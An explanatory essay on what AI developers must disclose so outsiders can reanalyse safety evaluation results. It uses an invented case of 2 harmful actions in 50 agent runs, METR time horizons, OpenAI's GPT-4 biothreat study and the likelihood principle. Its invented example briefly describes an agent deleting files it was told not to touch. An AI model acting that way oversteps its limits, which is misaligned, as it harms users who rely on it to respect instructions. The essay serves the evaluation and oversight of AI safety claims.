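# What must be disclosed so that outsiders can reanalyse a reported AI safety result

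## Reanalysis and the steps from a test run to a safety claim

Reanalysis is a new analysis of a finished study's data by someone who did not carry out the study. In AI safety, the studies are mostly evaluations, in which a developer or an outside tester gives an AI model a set of tasks and records what it does. Developers publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, and often conclude from them that the model passed or that its rate of harmful behaviour is below some limit. Outsiders can check whether the data support that conclusion only by using the materials the developer has shared.

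Those materials are often few. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists typical safety claims with the materials a reader would need to check them. One example is the claim that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Checking it requires the prompts, the model version, the judging procedure and the scoring rubric. According to the paper, the developer typically withholds the prompts and omits the raters' instructions. This is a position paper in favour of stricter rules, and it doesn't count how often this pattern occurs.

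### Reanalysis, reproduction and replication

Outsiders can check a study in several ways, and the names for them overlap. Reproducing a result means running the original analysis again on the original data to see whether it gives the same numbers. Replicating a study means repeating it with newly collected data. Reanalysing a study means using the original data, but possibly with a different analysis.

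Here, "reproduction" and "replication" have the meanings given in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), whose committee found that some fields use the two words the other way round. Machine learning has a further term, "robust", which *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a conference's reproducibility programme, uses for work that applies a different analysis to the same data.

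Researchers have used one public data set for both reproduction and reanalysis. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, summarises an AI's ability at software work as a "time horizon", which is how long a professional engineer takes to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's records of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. A METR research note had reported that a variant of METR's statistical model, with a single slope for all AIs, predicted unseen tasks better than the original version. Nguyen and Fithian reran that comparison and reproduced the result.

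Then they changed the analysis. The single-slope version has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α stands for the ability of the particular AI and β is the common slope. It follows that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve and let the data determine its shape. The curve turned out nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so that a rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller step than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. For some AIs with horizons in the low minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's own 95% intervals. The exponential growth over time, the best-known feature of METR's chart, they did not dispute. They could do all this because METR had released a table with one row per run, giving the AI,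 the task, the outcome and the human time. Nobody could have fitted the new curve from the chart.

The SCORE project in the social sciences tried to replicate 274 published effects by collecting new data. However, *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) found that one original study and one replication of typical size often provide too little information for a definite verdict. To replicate an AI evaluation, an outsider needs the model version and the tasks and must pay for the runs, while a reanalysis needs only the records.

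### From model to claim

Suppose a developer runs a frontier model evaluation, which is a test of one of the most capable models of its time. The model is tested as an agent, meaning a system that plans and acts through tools such as a file editor or a web browser. The developer collects 50 runs, each one attempt at a task. In 2 of them, the model takes a harmful action, such as deleting files it was told not to touch. The developer reports that the harmful-action rate is below 10%. These figures are invented, but the steps from the model to the claim are the usual ones, and information is lost at each step.

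The test begins with a model version and its settings. Governments from ten jurisdictions cooperate on testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), lists settings that testers should record, including the randomness of the model's outputs, how much reasoning the model may do, whether safeguards are on, and which company serves the model. The company matters because the same model may have materially different capabilities when served by different companies. If the developer gives only the model's name, a reader cannot tell which configuration produced the 50 runs.

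The tasks in a test are a selection from all those the testers might have set. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same percentage can estimate either, but the uncertainty differs. Testers also decide how many times to run each task. A reported total of 50 runs could mean 50 tasks attempted once each or 10 tasks attempted five times each.

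Every run produces a transcript. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide it into the inputs the agent receives, the loop in which it reasons and calls tools (from a handful of calls to thousands of steps), and the final submission with its grading. A transcript can still be incomplete, because instructions may come from the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider, and it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent received.

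A scorer, which may be a person, a program or another model, then turns the transcript into a score. This step discards most of the detail. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code. An agent that passes may have copied the answer from the project's history. In the invented example, the 48 runs without a harmful action could include some in which the model refused to start, or tried something harmful and failed. The scorer can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug in one of METR's task suites that understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

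The developer then combines the scores into one overall number, which depends on the method used. Suppose the developer ran ten tasks five times each, and the model did something harmful in two of the 50 runs, each on a different task. Then 4% of runs were harmful, but 20% of tasks had at least one harmful run. A reader who has only the 4% cannot work out the 20%. For this sort of reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls summary statistics "insufficient on their own" and advises testers to keep full logs.

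A careful developer adds an interval to a score to show how far chance alone might have moved it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. That interval accounts for chance in which questions were drawn, but not for a faulty scorer or a badly chosen set of tasks.

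The last step is the safety claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues call a bare score descriptive and a statement that a model is "safe enough" normative, because the second supports a decision such as releasing the model. To get from the score to that statement, somebody has to decide that 10% is an acceptable limit and that the test resembles the conditions of use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that an observed harm rate depends jointly on the model, the elicitation (testers' efforts to draw the behaviour out), the scoring rule, the threat the testers have in mind and the sampling method. The rate can therefore change when the model has not, so "below 10%" does not describe the model alone.

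### What 2 harmful actions in 50 runs can show

Write θ for the harmful-action rate, the probability that a run under the test conditions contains a harmful action. Assume for now that θ is the same in every run and that the runs are independent. The probability of exactly 2 harmful runs in 50 is then

1225 × θ² × (1 − θ)⁴⁸

where 1225 is the number of ways to place 2 harmful runs among 50. With the data held fixed and θ allowed to vary, this expression is the likelihood function. The constant plays no part in comparing one rate with another, so statisticians usually drop it and write the likelihood as proportional to θ²(1 − θ)⁴⁸. Its logarithm has slope 2/θ − 48/(1 − θ), which is zero at θ = 0.04, so a rate of 4% makes the observed data most probable. At a rate of 10% the same data are about 3.5 times less probable than at 4%, and at 20% about 250 times less.

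The likelihood gives the probability of the data for each possible rate. Getting a probability for the rate itself also requires a prior, which is the set of probabilities a person gives to the possible rates before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, which is the set of probabilities after seeing the data. If someone starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable, their posterior probability that the rate is below 10% is about 90%.

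When there are only two candidate rates, the calculation is a single multiplication of odds. Suppose a sceptic considers only 4% and 10%, and thinks 10% is four times as probable. The data multiply the odds in favour of 4% by 3.5, from 1:4 to a little under even, which raises the sceptic's probability for 4% to 47%. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, uses the same rule to show how little evidence a test provides about rare harms. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, that result is 0.77 times as probable under a harm rate of 0.1% as under 0.05%, which is hardly evidence either way.

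Many published analyses avoid priors and use p-values. A p-value is the probability, if a stated hypothesis is true, of data at least as far from it as those observed. Here the hypothesis to rule out is a rate of 10%, and the probability of 2 or fewer harmful runs in 50 at that rate is 0.11. The customary cut-off is 0.05, so by that convention the developer has not shown that the rate is below 10%. (The calculation also takes it that the testers had settled on 50 runs beforehand; a different stopping rule, the rule by which they decided to collect no more data, can change the p-value.)

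A confidence interval belongs to the same approach. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repetitions of the study, would capture the true rate at least 95% of the time. For 2 in 50, the standard exact method gives 0.5% to 13.7%, which includes the developer's limit of 10%. The best single estimate, 4%, is well under the limit, and a person with a flat prior is 90% sure of the claim, but a conventional test does not establish it. Each calculation is correct for a different question, and a reader who has the two counts can do all of them.

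The two counts are enough because, under the assumptions above, they are a sufficient statistic, meaning they keep all the information the data contain about θ if the statistical model is right. The order of the runs, for instance, would add nothing. Real evaluation data often violate the assumption of independence. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the runs in METR's records were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts by one AI at one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, so five of them provide less information than attempts at five different tasks, and the two counts alone no longer capture all the information in the data.

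### Three questions an outsider may ask

To check the arithmetic, an outsider needs to do a reproduction. In the invented example this takes a minute, because 2 divided by 50 is 4% and anyone can recompute the interval. With hundreds of tasks and several weighting rules, the checker needs the data and the code.

Even when the arithmetic is correct, a conclusion may not hold up under other reasonable analyses. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) report on a project in which at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 published studies. The organisers had already dropped studies whose original numbers they could not reproduce. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% led to the original conclusion, 24% to no effect or an unclear one, and 2% to the opposite. Only 34% of the effect sizes that the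 organisers could compare came within a narrow margin of the original. These percentages may not carry over to AI, because a count of harmful runs leaves an analyst fewer choices than a typical social science data set. Still, the METR case shows that changing the statistical model can change AI results too. Some choices matter most when a claim goes beyond the observed range. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the assumption that agents have a constant risk of failing for each minute a task would take a human. If the assumption holds, one can predict the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, but the essay calls the evidence for it "merely suggestive".

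An outsider may also ask whether the number measures what the developer says it measures, a property researchers call construct validity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety scores as a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because testers first reduce an abstract idea such as harmlessness to a set of prompts, and then reduce the model's answers to numbers. A measure that works for one kind of task can also fail for another. The time a task takes humans predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but METR found only a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks. Recalculating 2 out of 50 would not reveal that the scorer had missed a third harmful action, or that the tasks gave the model little opportunity to do harm. An outsider has to look at the tasks and the transcripts to find such problems.

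There are three main positions on how much a developer should have to share. The first is that the reported result, such as a rate of 4% with its interval, is enough. The second is that the likelihood function is enough because, given a statistical model, it contains all the evidence in the data about the parameter θ. The third is that outsiders need more than either, such as the stopping rule, the list of tests run, the outcome of every run, or the transcripts.

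## Reporting only the result

On this view, a developer need only publish a verdict, such as "pass", or an estimate with its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value. For the 50 invented runs, the estimate is 4% and the standard error is the square root of 0.04 × 0.96 / 50, or about 2.8 percentage points.

Reporting only the result has practical advantages. Most customers and officials want one number and would not use a table of runs. Publishing only a rate also avoids releasing the underlying prompts and transcripts, which may contain instructions for causing harm.

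Reporting only the result can also be defended on statistical grounds. With enough data, the likelihood function is close to a normal curve centred on the estimate. A normal curve is determined by its centre and width, so a reader who has the estimate and its standard error can closely approximate the likelihood function and combine it with any prior.

For a rate as low as 4%, "enough data" means a lot of runs. Under a normal curve, a rate two standard errors above the estimate makes the data 7.4 times less probable than the estimate does. The exact figure would be fairly close, at 6.3, if the developer had found 200 harmful runs in 5,000, but it is only 3.1 for 2 in 50. With 2 in 50, the exact 95% interval extends to 13.7%, above the developer's limit of 10%, so the data don't establish the safety claim. The normal curve makes the claim appear established because its interval runs from −1.4%,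 which is impossible, to 9.4%, which is under the limit.

A reader who knows how the developer calculated the standard error can use it and the estimate to recover the counts. Dividing 0.04 × 0.96 by the square of the standard error gives 50 runs (49 if the standard error is rounded to 2.8 percentage points), and 4% of 50 is 2. This method fails if the developer widened the standard error because repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same outcome, since the division then gives fewer runs than there were.

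### From 2 in 50 to "4%" to "pass"

A reader given only "4%", without a standard error, cannot tell whether the evidence for the claim is weak or overwhelming, because the figure could stand for 1 harmful run in 25, 2 in 50, 4 in 100 or 20 in 500. A result of 1 in 25 is 1.9 times as probable if the true rate is 4% as it is if the true rate is 10%. For 2 in 50 the ratio is 3.5, for 4 in 100 it is 13, and for 20 in 500 it is about 300,000. The upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval falls from 20.4% with 25 runs to 9.9% with 100.

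Reporting only "pass" leaves out more. Suppose the developer's rule was to pass the model if fewer than 10% of the 50 runs were harmful, so at most four. The table shows the evidence from each passing result and what two readers would conclude from it. Both readers consider only the rates 4% and 10%. One starts out thinking the two rates are equally probable, and the other, the sceptic, starts out thinking 10% is four times as probable as 4%.

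| What the reader learns | How strongly it favours 4% over 10% | Even-handed reader's probability for 4% | Sceptic's probability for 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 harmful runs | 25 | 96% | 86% |
| 1 harmful run | 9.5 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 harmful runs | 3.5 | 78% | 47% |
| 3 harmful runs | 1.3 | 57% | 25% |
| 4 harmful runs | 0.5 | 33% | 11% |
| only "pass" | 2.2 | 69% | 36% |

With four harmful runs the model passes, although that result is twice as probable at the 10% rate the developer wants to rule out as at 4%. A bare "pass" is 2.2 times as probable at 4% as at 10%, because the probability of four or fewer harmful runs is 95% at 4% and 43% at 10%. Readers who are told only that the model passed can't calculate this ratio, because they also need the number of runs and the pass mark.

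### The statistician and the remote client

Statisticians have studied a general form of this problem since the 1960s. In *Bayesian Statisticians and Remote Clients*, Hildreth (1963) considered a client who must make a decision and a statistician who analyses the relevant observation. The client wants to use Bayes' theorem to combine a prior with the data, but the two have difficulty exchanging information. For instance, the statistician doesn't know the client's prior and so cannot send the client's posterior. Hildreth listed the "parcels of information" that the statistician might send instead. For the 50 runs, these could include the verdict, the estimate, the estimate with its standard error, the posterior under a stated prior, the likelihood function, or the record of every run.

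Andrews and Shapiro (2021), in *A Model of Scientific Communication*, extended the problem to a whole audience of clients who disagree with one another. In their model an analyst publicly commits to a rule c, which turns data X into a report c(X). Each reader a has a prior over the unknown quantity θ and suffers a loss L(d, θ) after taking decision d. There are two ways to judge the rule. Decision risk is the loss a reader expects if the report itself is the decision:

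R(c) = E[L(c(X), θ)]

Communication risk is the loss the reader expects when free to learn from the report and then choose the best decision for themselves:

R\*(c) = E[min over d of E[L(d, θ) | c(X)]]

Both averages, written E, use the reader's own prior.

The paper's first example is a trial of deworming drugs. Everyone agrees that the drugs cannot reduce children's weight gain, but in a small trial the treated children may still gain less by chance. The readers are governments that must decide how much to subsidise the drugs, and each government's loss is the squared distance between its subsidy and the true effect. One rule is to report the measured difference in weight gain even if it is negative, and the other is to report zero in place of any negative difference.

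Suppose the true effect is 0.2 kg and the trial measures −0.1 kg. Setting the subsidy at −0.1, which would be a tax on the drugs, gives a squared error of 0.09, while setting it at zero gives 0.04. The true effect is never negative, so zero is always closer to it than a negative number is, and the second rule has the lower decision risk for every government. The first rule is better for communication, because a result of −0.5 is stronger evidence against a large benefit than a result of −0.1, and a government that receives "zero" in both cases cannot tell them apart. Replacing negative results with zero when reporting has no offsetting benefit, because a government that receives −0.1 can itself set the subsidy at zero or above.

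Researchers in this field seem to behave as the communication model predicts. In a 1996 trial, treated children gained 0.9 kg on average and untreated children 1.0 kg. Andrews and Shapiro found that neither this study nor three others with negative estimates reported zero instead.

In their second example, several treatments do equally well in a trial, and an analyst who has to recommend one might as well pick at random. But a doctor with some reason to prefer one of the treatments would want to know that the trial was inconclusive, which the recommendation doesn't show. Similarly, an evaluator who must report either "pass" or "fail" can't show that a safety result was borderline.

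The two risks do not differ when there is only one reader, or when all readers share the same prior and losses. The analyst can then work out what the reader would decide and report that. Suppose instead that each reader in the table wants to use the 50 runs to guess correctly whether the rate is 4% or 10%. The even-handed reader should guess 4% after three harmful runs or fewer, and the sceptic only after one or none. The even-handed reader could rely on a verdict that allows up to three harmful runs, but it would mislead the sceptic if there were two or three.

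Communication risk measures what each reader loses. If the developer reports only "pass" or "fail" by its own pass mark of four, the even-handed reader expects to guess wrongly 24% of the time. The sceptic would guess 10% whatever the verdict, and expects to be wrong 20% of the time. If the developer reports the number of harmful runs, the two readers apply different cut-offs to it, and their expected error rates fall to 19% and 15% respectively.

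A verdict may therefore be enough inside a company, where the board makes one decision for everyone. Andrews and Shapiro give a similar example of a government committee that decides which treatment to reimburse for all practitioners. Regulators, customers and independent researchers don't have to adopt the developer's decision, and they have different priors and different things to lose, so they need the evidence in a form they can use themselves.

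Andrews and Shapiro assume that the analyst wants to help every reader and has announced the reporting rule before seeing the data. But a developer testing its own product has an interest in the outcome, and its readers may not know the rule. The argument for reporting more than a verdict holds even for a perfectly honest analyst, so a conflict of interest can only strengthen it.

None of this requires the analyst to send everything. In the lecture slides *Recent Developments in Econometrics for Transparency and Communication*, Andrews acknowledges that publishing the full data is sometimes impractical and that papers exist partly to condense it. He recommends reporting each estimate with its sensitivity, the amount the estimate shifts if an assumption is wrong by one unit. A reader who believes the assumption is off by some amount can then correct the estimate without the data, by multiplying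 that amount by the sensitivity and subtracting the result. The same approach works for some doubts about an AI evaluation. A reader who thinks the scorer catches only half of all harmful actions can double the 4% to 8%. A reader who doesn't know how often the scorer fails can't make this correction.

### What an approximate report costs its readers

An estimate with a standard error is usually an approximation, so a defender of short reports needs to know how much harm the approximation does. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors* (2026), published in *Econometrica* in May, models an analyst who reports an approximate posterior to readers, who then make decisions as if it were exact. The paper proves upper bounds on the readers' regret, which is the extra loss from using the approximation instead of the true posterior.

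The bounds become simpler if the readers face only certain kinds of decision. If their priors are also restricted, the analyst can replace the posterior with a bootstrap distribution, which is made by drawing many new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and recalculating the estimate each time. The paper also proposes a way to check whether a normal distribution based on the estimate and standard error is a good enough approximation, and to improve the report if it isn't. It tries these proposals on the articles in the 2021 *American Economic Review* that used a bootstrap.

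For the 50 runs, a reader who takes "4%, standard error 2.8 points" as a normal posterior puts the probability that the rate exceeds 10% at 1.5%. The exact posterior from a flat prior gives 10%. Suppose this reader's loss is 1 unit from delaying the model, and 20 units from releasing it if the rate is above 10% and nothing otherwise. The expected loss from release is 0.3 units under the normal posterior, so the reader releases the model. It is 2.1 units under the exact posterior, so the reader should have waited, and the regret is 1.1 units. A reader who would delay only if the probability were above 15% would release the model under either posterior and have no regret.

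Reporting only a percentage and its standard error is enough when counts are large or the decision isn't close. But safety evaluations often look for rare events in few runs and compare the result with a limit, and the normal curve is least reliable in those cases. Reporting the counts fixes this and takes less space, since "2 of 50" is shorter than "4%, standard error 2.8 points".

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and biological threats

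Real studies are rarely as simple as one count. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of whether GPT-4, its leading model at the time, helped people find information for making a biological weapon. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet, making four groups of 25. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the non-experts with GPT-4 used the standard model.

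Each participant did five tasks, one for each stage from planning an attack to releasing the agent. Graders scored the answers for accuracy on a 10-point scale, without knowing which had involved GPT-4. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the differences were not statistically significant.

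That last statement depended on a correction for multiple tests. When researchers run many tests at a cut-off of 0.05, some p-values will fall below it by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests to allow for this. OpenAI used five measures (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time and self-rated difficulty), five tasks and two levels of expertise. If all 50 comparisons counted, the cut-off would drop to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

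Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the footnote contained the real finding. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who search through many possible effects without a clear hypothesis. He thought the obvious question here was whether access to a language model makes people more accurate, which one simple test of total accuracy would answer. He accused OpenAI of underreporting a risk, probably by accident. *AI 49 bioweapon testing begins*, a commentary written at the time, called the improvement among experts too consistent to be a coincidence and suggested repeating the study with more people.

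Marcus makes a good case about the choice of statistical test, and OpenAI partly concedes it. It warns in its report that many statistical methods are designed to limit false alarms, while in a safety test a missed danger may be much worse. One of his supporting arguments is weaker. He notes that on each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it reached a high score, and compares this to five coin tosses all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If chance had put a few stronger people in the GPT-4 group, that group would have tended to lead on every task, so the five results are not independent.

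Readers can recompute one part of the study because OpenAI published how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, the level it treated as worrying. Marcus points to the fourth-stage task, formulation, where 1 of 25 experts reached that score without GPT-4 and 4 of 25 reached it with GPT-4. He writes that one could read this as experts being four times more likely to succeed with GPT-4.

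Fisher's exact test takes the five high scorers as given and asks how often chance alone would divide them so unevenly between two groups of 25. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose 5 people from 50. In 316,250 of them exactly one comes from the internet-only group, and in 53,130 none does. Together these make up 17% of the total. Counting equally lopsided splits in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.35. (OpenAI used Barnard's test, which does not fix the total at five, and also found no significant difference.)

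Readers can also analyse the same counts without a p-value. If GPT-4 makes no difference, the best-fitting success rate is 10% for both groups. If it does make a difference, the best-fitting rates are 4% and 16%, which make the data only 2.9 times as probable as the shared 10% rate does. The fourfold difference is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 helped, not evidence that it didn't.

Outsiders cannot run the test Marcus wanted, because it requires the spread of the experts' total scores as well as the average gain of 0.88, and the spread was not reported. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided t-test, the kind OpenAI used, gives a p-value below 0.05 if the standard deviation of the experts' average scores is under about 1.9 points. A reader may infer from the footnote that it was, assuming the footnote refers to the experts and to the same test. But the reader cannot tell how far under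 it was, and therefore how strong the evidence was.

A table with the mean and standard deviation for each task would not be enough either, because the spread of participants' averages also depends on how strongly their five scores are correlated. If the standard deviation was 2.5 points on every task and the correlation between any two tasks was 0.4, the averages would have a standard deviation of 1.80 and the result would be significant. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be 1.94 and the result would narrowly miss significance. To find out what the correlation was, an outsider needs each participant's five scores.

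It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI ever released the individual scores. In the results section, OpenAI promises "raw data" in the appendix, and the page has a heading for data downloads, but its text does not include the scores. Marcus worked from a published table and a footnote. OpenAI withheld the tasks and the grading rubric because they could help an attacker, but that reason would hardly apply to 100 rows of marks out of 10 with the names removed.

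Other people stated the result more firmly than OpenAI had. OpenAI wrote that the gain was too small to be conclusive, but a forum post summarised the study under the title *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. The poster added a note about Marcus's objection only after a reader raised it. Another reader observed that, with the internet alone, the biology experts did not seem to do notably better than the students. This reader wanted to see bioweapons experts clearly outscore students, to confirm that the test measured something relevant, but could not find such a result in the report.

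With individual scores, outsiders could settle the argument over the correction, but not every doubt about the study. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that a participant who missed an early step received no credit for later steps, even correct ones. Someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could therefore score about the same as someone who knew nothing. If GPT-4 mainly helped people with the later steps, the scores would understate its effect, and a reanalyst would need the written answers to detect it.

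## Reporting only the likelihood

A developer who publishes the likelihood function gives readers more information than a verdict would, without necessarily sharing the data behind it. For the 50 invented runs, the function is θ²(1 − θ)⁴⁸, where θ is the harmful-action rate. Many statisticians hold that, given the statistical model, this expression contains all the information the runs provide about θ. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that a developer need share nothing else.

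### The likelihood principle

Consider two experiments about the same unknown quantity θ. The first has the result x and the second has the result y, and their probabilities satisfy

P₁(x; θ) = c × P₂(y; θ) for every value of θ

where c is a positive number that does not depend on θ. The likelihood principle is the claim that x and y are then the same evidence about θ. Wolpert, in *Statistical Inference*, a set of lecture notes, gives a plainer version: all the evidence about θ from an observation lies in the likelihood function.

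*Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, 2026) uses two tiny experiments, which can be pictured as alarms for unsafe AI models. Alarm A goes off with probability 0.1 if a model is safe and 0.2 if it is unsafe. For alarm B, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. Either alarm is twice as likely to go off if the model is unsafe, so under the likelihood principle the two alarms provide the same evidence when they go off. But if the hypothesis is that the model is safe, the p-value is 0.1 for alarm A and 0.2 for alarm B.

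P-values and confidence intervals conflict with the likelihood principle because they depend on the probabilities of results that did not occur. For example, changing the stopping rule can change a p-value while only multiplying the likelihood by a constant. Some Bayesian methods that derive the prior from the design of the experiment conflict with the principle for the same reason.

Wolpert's notes give an example of what can go wrong without the principle. An observation can be 1, 2 or 3, and a test rejects hypothesis H₀ in favour of H₁ if it is 1 or 2. The test errs only 1% of the time whichever hypothesis is true. However, an observation of 1 has a probability of 0.009 under H₀ and 0.001 under H₁, so whenever it occurs, the test rejects the hypothesis under which it is nine times as probable.

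### Birnbaum's argument

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two premises that most of its opponents accepted. The first, the sufficiency principle, is that two results of the same experiment provide the same evidence about θ if a sufficient statistic has the same value for both. For independent runs with the same harmful-action rate, the two counts are a sufficient statistic.

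The second premise, the conditionality principle, comes from an example that David Cox published in 1958. A laboratory has two instruments and tosses a fair coin to decide which to use. Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, gives them variances of 1 and 1,000,000, so their typical errors are 1 and 1,000. Suppose the coin selects the imprecise instrument, it shows 1,500, and the analyst tests whether the true value is zero. If it is, a reading at least that high has a probability of 0.067 with this instrument and is practically impossible with the precise one. Averaging over the coin toss gives a p-value of 0.033, below the customary cut-off of 0.05.

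This average is misleading, because the analyst knows which instrument produced the reading. Under the conditionality principle, a result from such a mixture of experiments provides the same evidence as if the experiment actually performed had been the only one planned. Similarly, a tester who tosses a coin to choose between 50 runs and 5,000, and gets 50, should report the precision of 50 runs.

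Birnbaum then imagined a coin toss between any two experiments with proportional likelihoods. For the alarms, suppose a tester tosses a fair coin to decide which one to use. The combined experiment has four outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability if the model is safe | Probability if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| the tester uses A, and it goes off | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| the tester uses A, and it stays silent | 0.45 | 0.40 |
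| the tester uses B, and it goes off | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| the tester uses B, and it stays silent | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Suppose someone hears only that an alarm went off. The probability that it was A is one third whether the model is safe (0.05/0.15) or unsafe (0.10/0.30), so learning which alarm it was would add no information about safety. A summary that merges these two outcomes and keeps the others apart is therefore a sufficient statistic, and by the sufficiency principle the two outcomes are the same evidence. By the conditionality principle, "the tester uses A, and it goes off" is the same evidence as A going off in an experiment with no coin toss, and likewise for B. A going off and B going off are therefore the same evidence, although their p-values differ. The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods, which gives the likelihood principle.

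Rougier (2017), in *Principles for Statistical Inference*, assumes even less than sufficiency. He chooses the odds of the imaginary coin so that the two outcomes are equally probable whatever θ is. In the alarm example, a coin that selects A two thirds of the time gives both outcomes a probability of 0.067 if the AI model is safe and 0.133 if it is unsafe. He then needs to assume only that the evidence depends on nothing outside the statistical model and the result, and that relabelling the possible results makes no difference. Both assumptions are hard to reject, so most of the dispute is about conditionality.

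### Objections and replies

Some critics block the proof by restricting its premises. As Mayo recounts, James Durbin proposed in 1970 to reduce the data to the shortest sufficient summary before applying conditionality. In the alarm example, that summary omits which alarm went off, so there is no coin toss to condition on. John Kalbfleisch proposed in 1975 to condition on the experiment performed before applying sufficiency. Sufficiency then applies only within that experiment and can't connect A to B. Evans, Fraser and Monette argued in 1986 that Birnbaum had used both principles in ways "contrary to the intentions of the principles", judging by the examples that made them attractive. In Cox's example, for instance, the laboratory actually tosses a coin, while Birnbaum's coin toss is hypothetical.

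The statistician Philip Dawid considers such restrictions logically sound but ad hoc. In a 2014 comment on Mayo's article, *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, he adds that some unwelcome consequences may remain even with these restrictions, including the irrelevance of the stopping rule. Gregory Gandenberger's *A new proof of the likelihood principle* (2015) uses different premises, chosen so that restrictions like Durbin's and Kalbfleisch's do not block the proof. Gandenberger nevertheless warns against giving up p-values and confidence intervals because of such proofs.

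In *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, Evans (2013) objected that Birnbaum had left out a hypothesis. The proof links results in a chain and concludes that the two ends are equivalent. Evans argued that this step needs its own justification, since two results can each be directly related to a third by conditionality without being directly related to each other. He also found that with the missing hypothesis added, the proof does not need sufficiency, and the theorem depends on a known flaw in conditionality.

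The flaw appears when conditionality covers more than coin tosses. Statisticians call any part of the data whose distribution does not depend on θ an ancillary statistic, and a stronger version of the principle allows conditioning on any of them. But one data set may have several. Evans gives an example in which θ is either 1 or 2 and the data have two parts, each ancillary by itself. If θ is 1 and both parts take their first value, the usual estimate is correct half the time when conditioning on one part and a third of the time when conditioning on the other. Someone who cares about error rates has no rule for choosing which part to condition on.

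Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, agree that this is a problem for users of error rates. Followers of the likelihood principle don't have to choose, because the likelihood ratio in the example is 2 either way. They add that Birnbaum's proof needs only the weaker version of conditionality, about coin tosses, provided one keeps sufficiency. They also argue that the hypothesis said to be missing was already there, because Birnbaum treated evidence as having one value for each experiment and result, so if the first value equals the second and the second equals the third, the first equals the third.

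Mayo objects that Birnbaum needed the analyst to average the two alarms' p-values and to reject that average at the same time. If one analyses the whole coin-toss experiment, the p-value for an alarm going off is 0.15, the average of 0.1 and 0.2, whichever alarm it was. The two outcomes then have equal p-values, as sufficiency requires. But Mayo takes conditionality to mean that the analyst must drop the average once they know which alarm went off, and the p-value is then 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. She concludes that one can accept both premises and still deny the likelihood principle.

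Dawid replies that Mayo is attacking a different principle. Birnbaum's conditionality equates the evidence from two situations and does not specify which p-value to calculate. Peña and Berger find that she also changes sufficiency, by applying it to the output of a statistical method rather than to the analyst's final conclusion. If sufficiency applies to the conclusion, an analyst who ends up with 0.1 for one alarm and 0.2 for the other has violated it. These critics accept that Mayo's versions of the premises do not imply the likelihood principle, but deny that her versions are Birnbaum's.

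They seem to be right about the logic, but Mayo makes a good case that many users of p-values only ever accepted the one-way instruction. She quotes Birnbaum himself, who wrote in 1975 that an unqualified equality had led him to "the monster of the likelihood axiom". He eventually accepted the likelihood principle only for a choice between two hypotheses fixed in advance, because it does not generally control the probability of misleading results.

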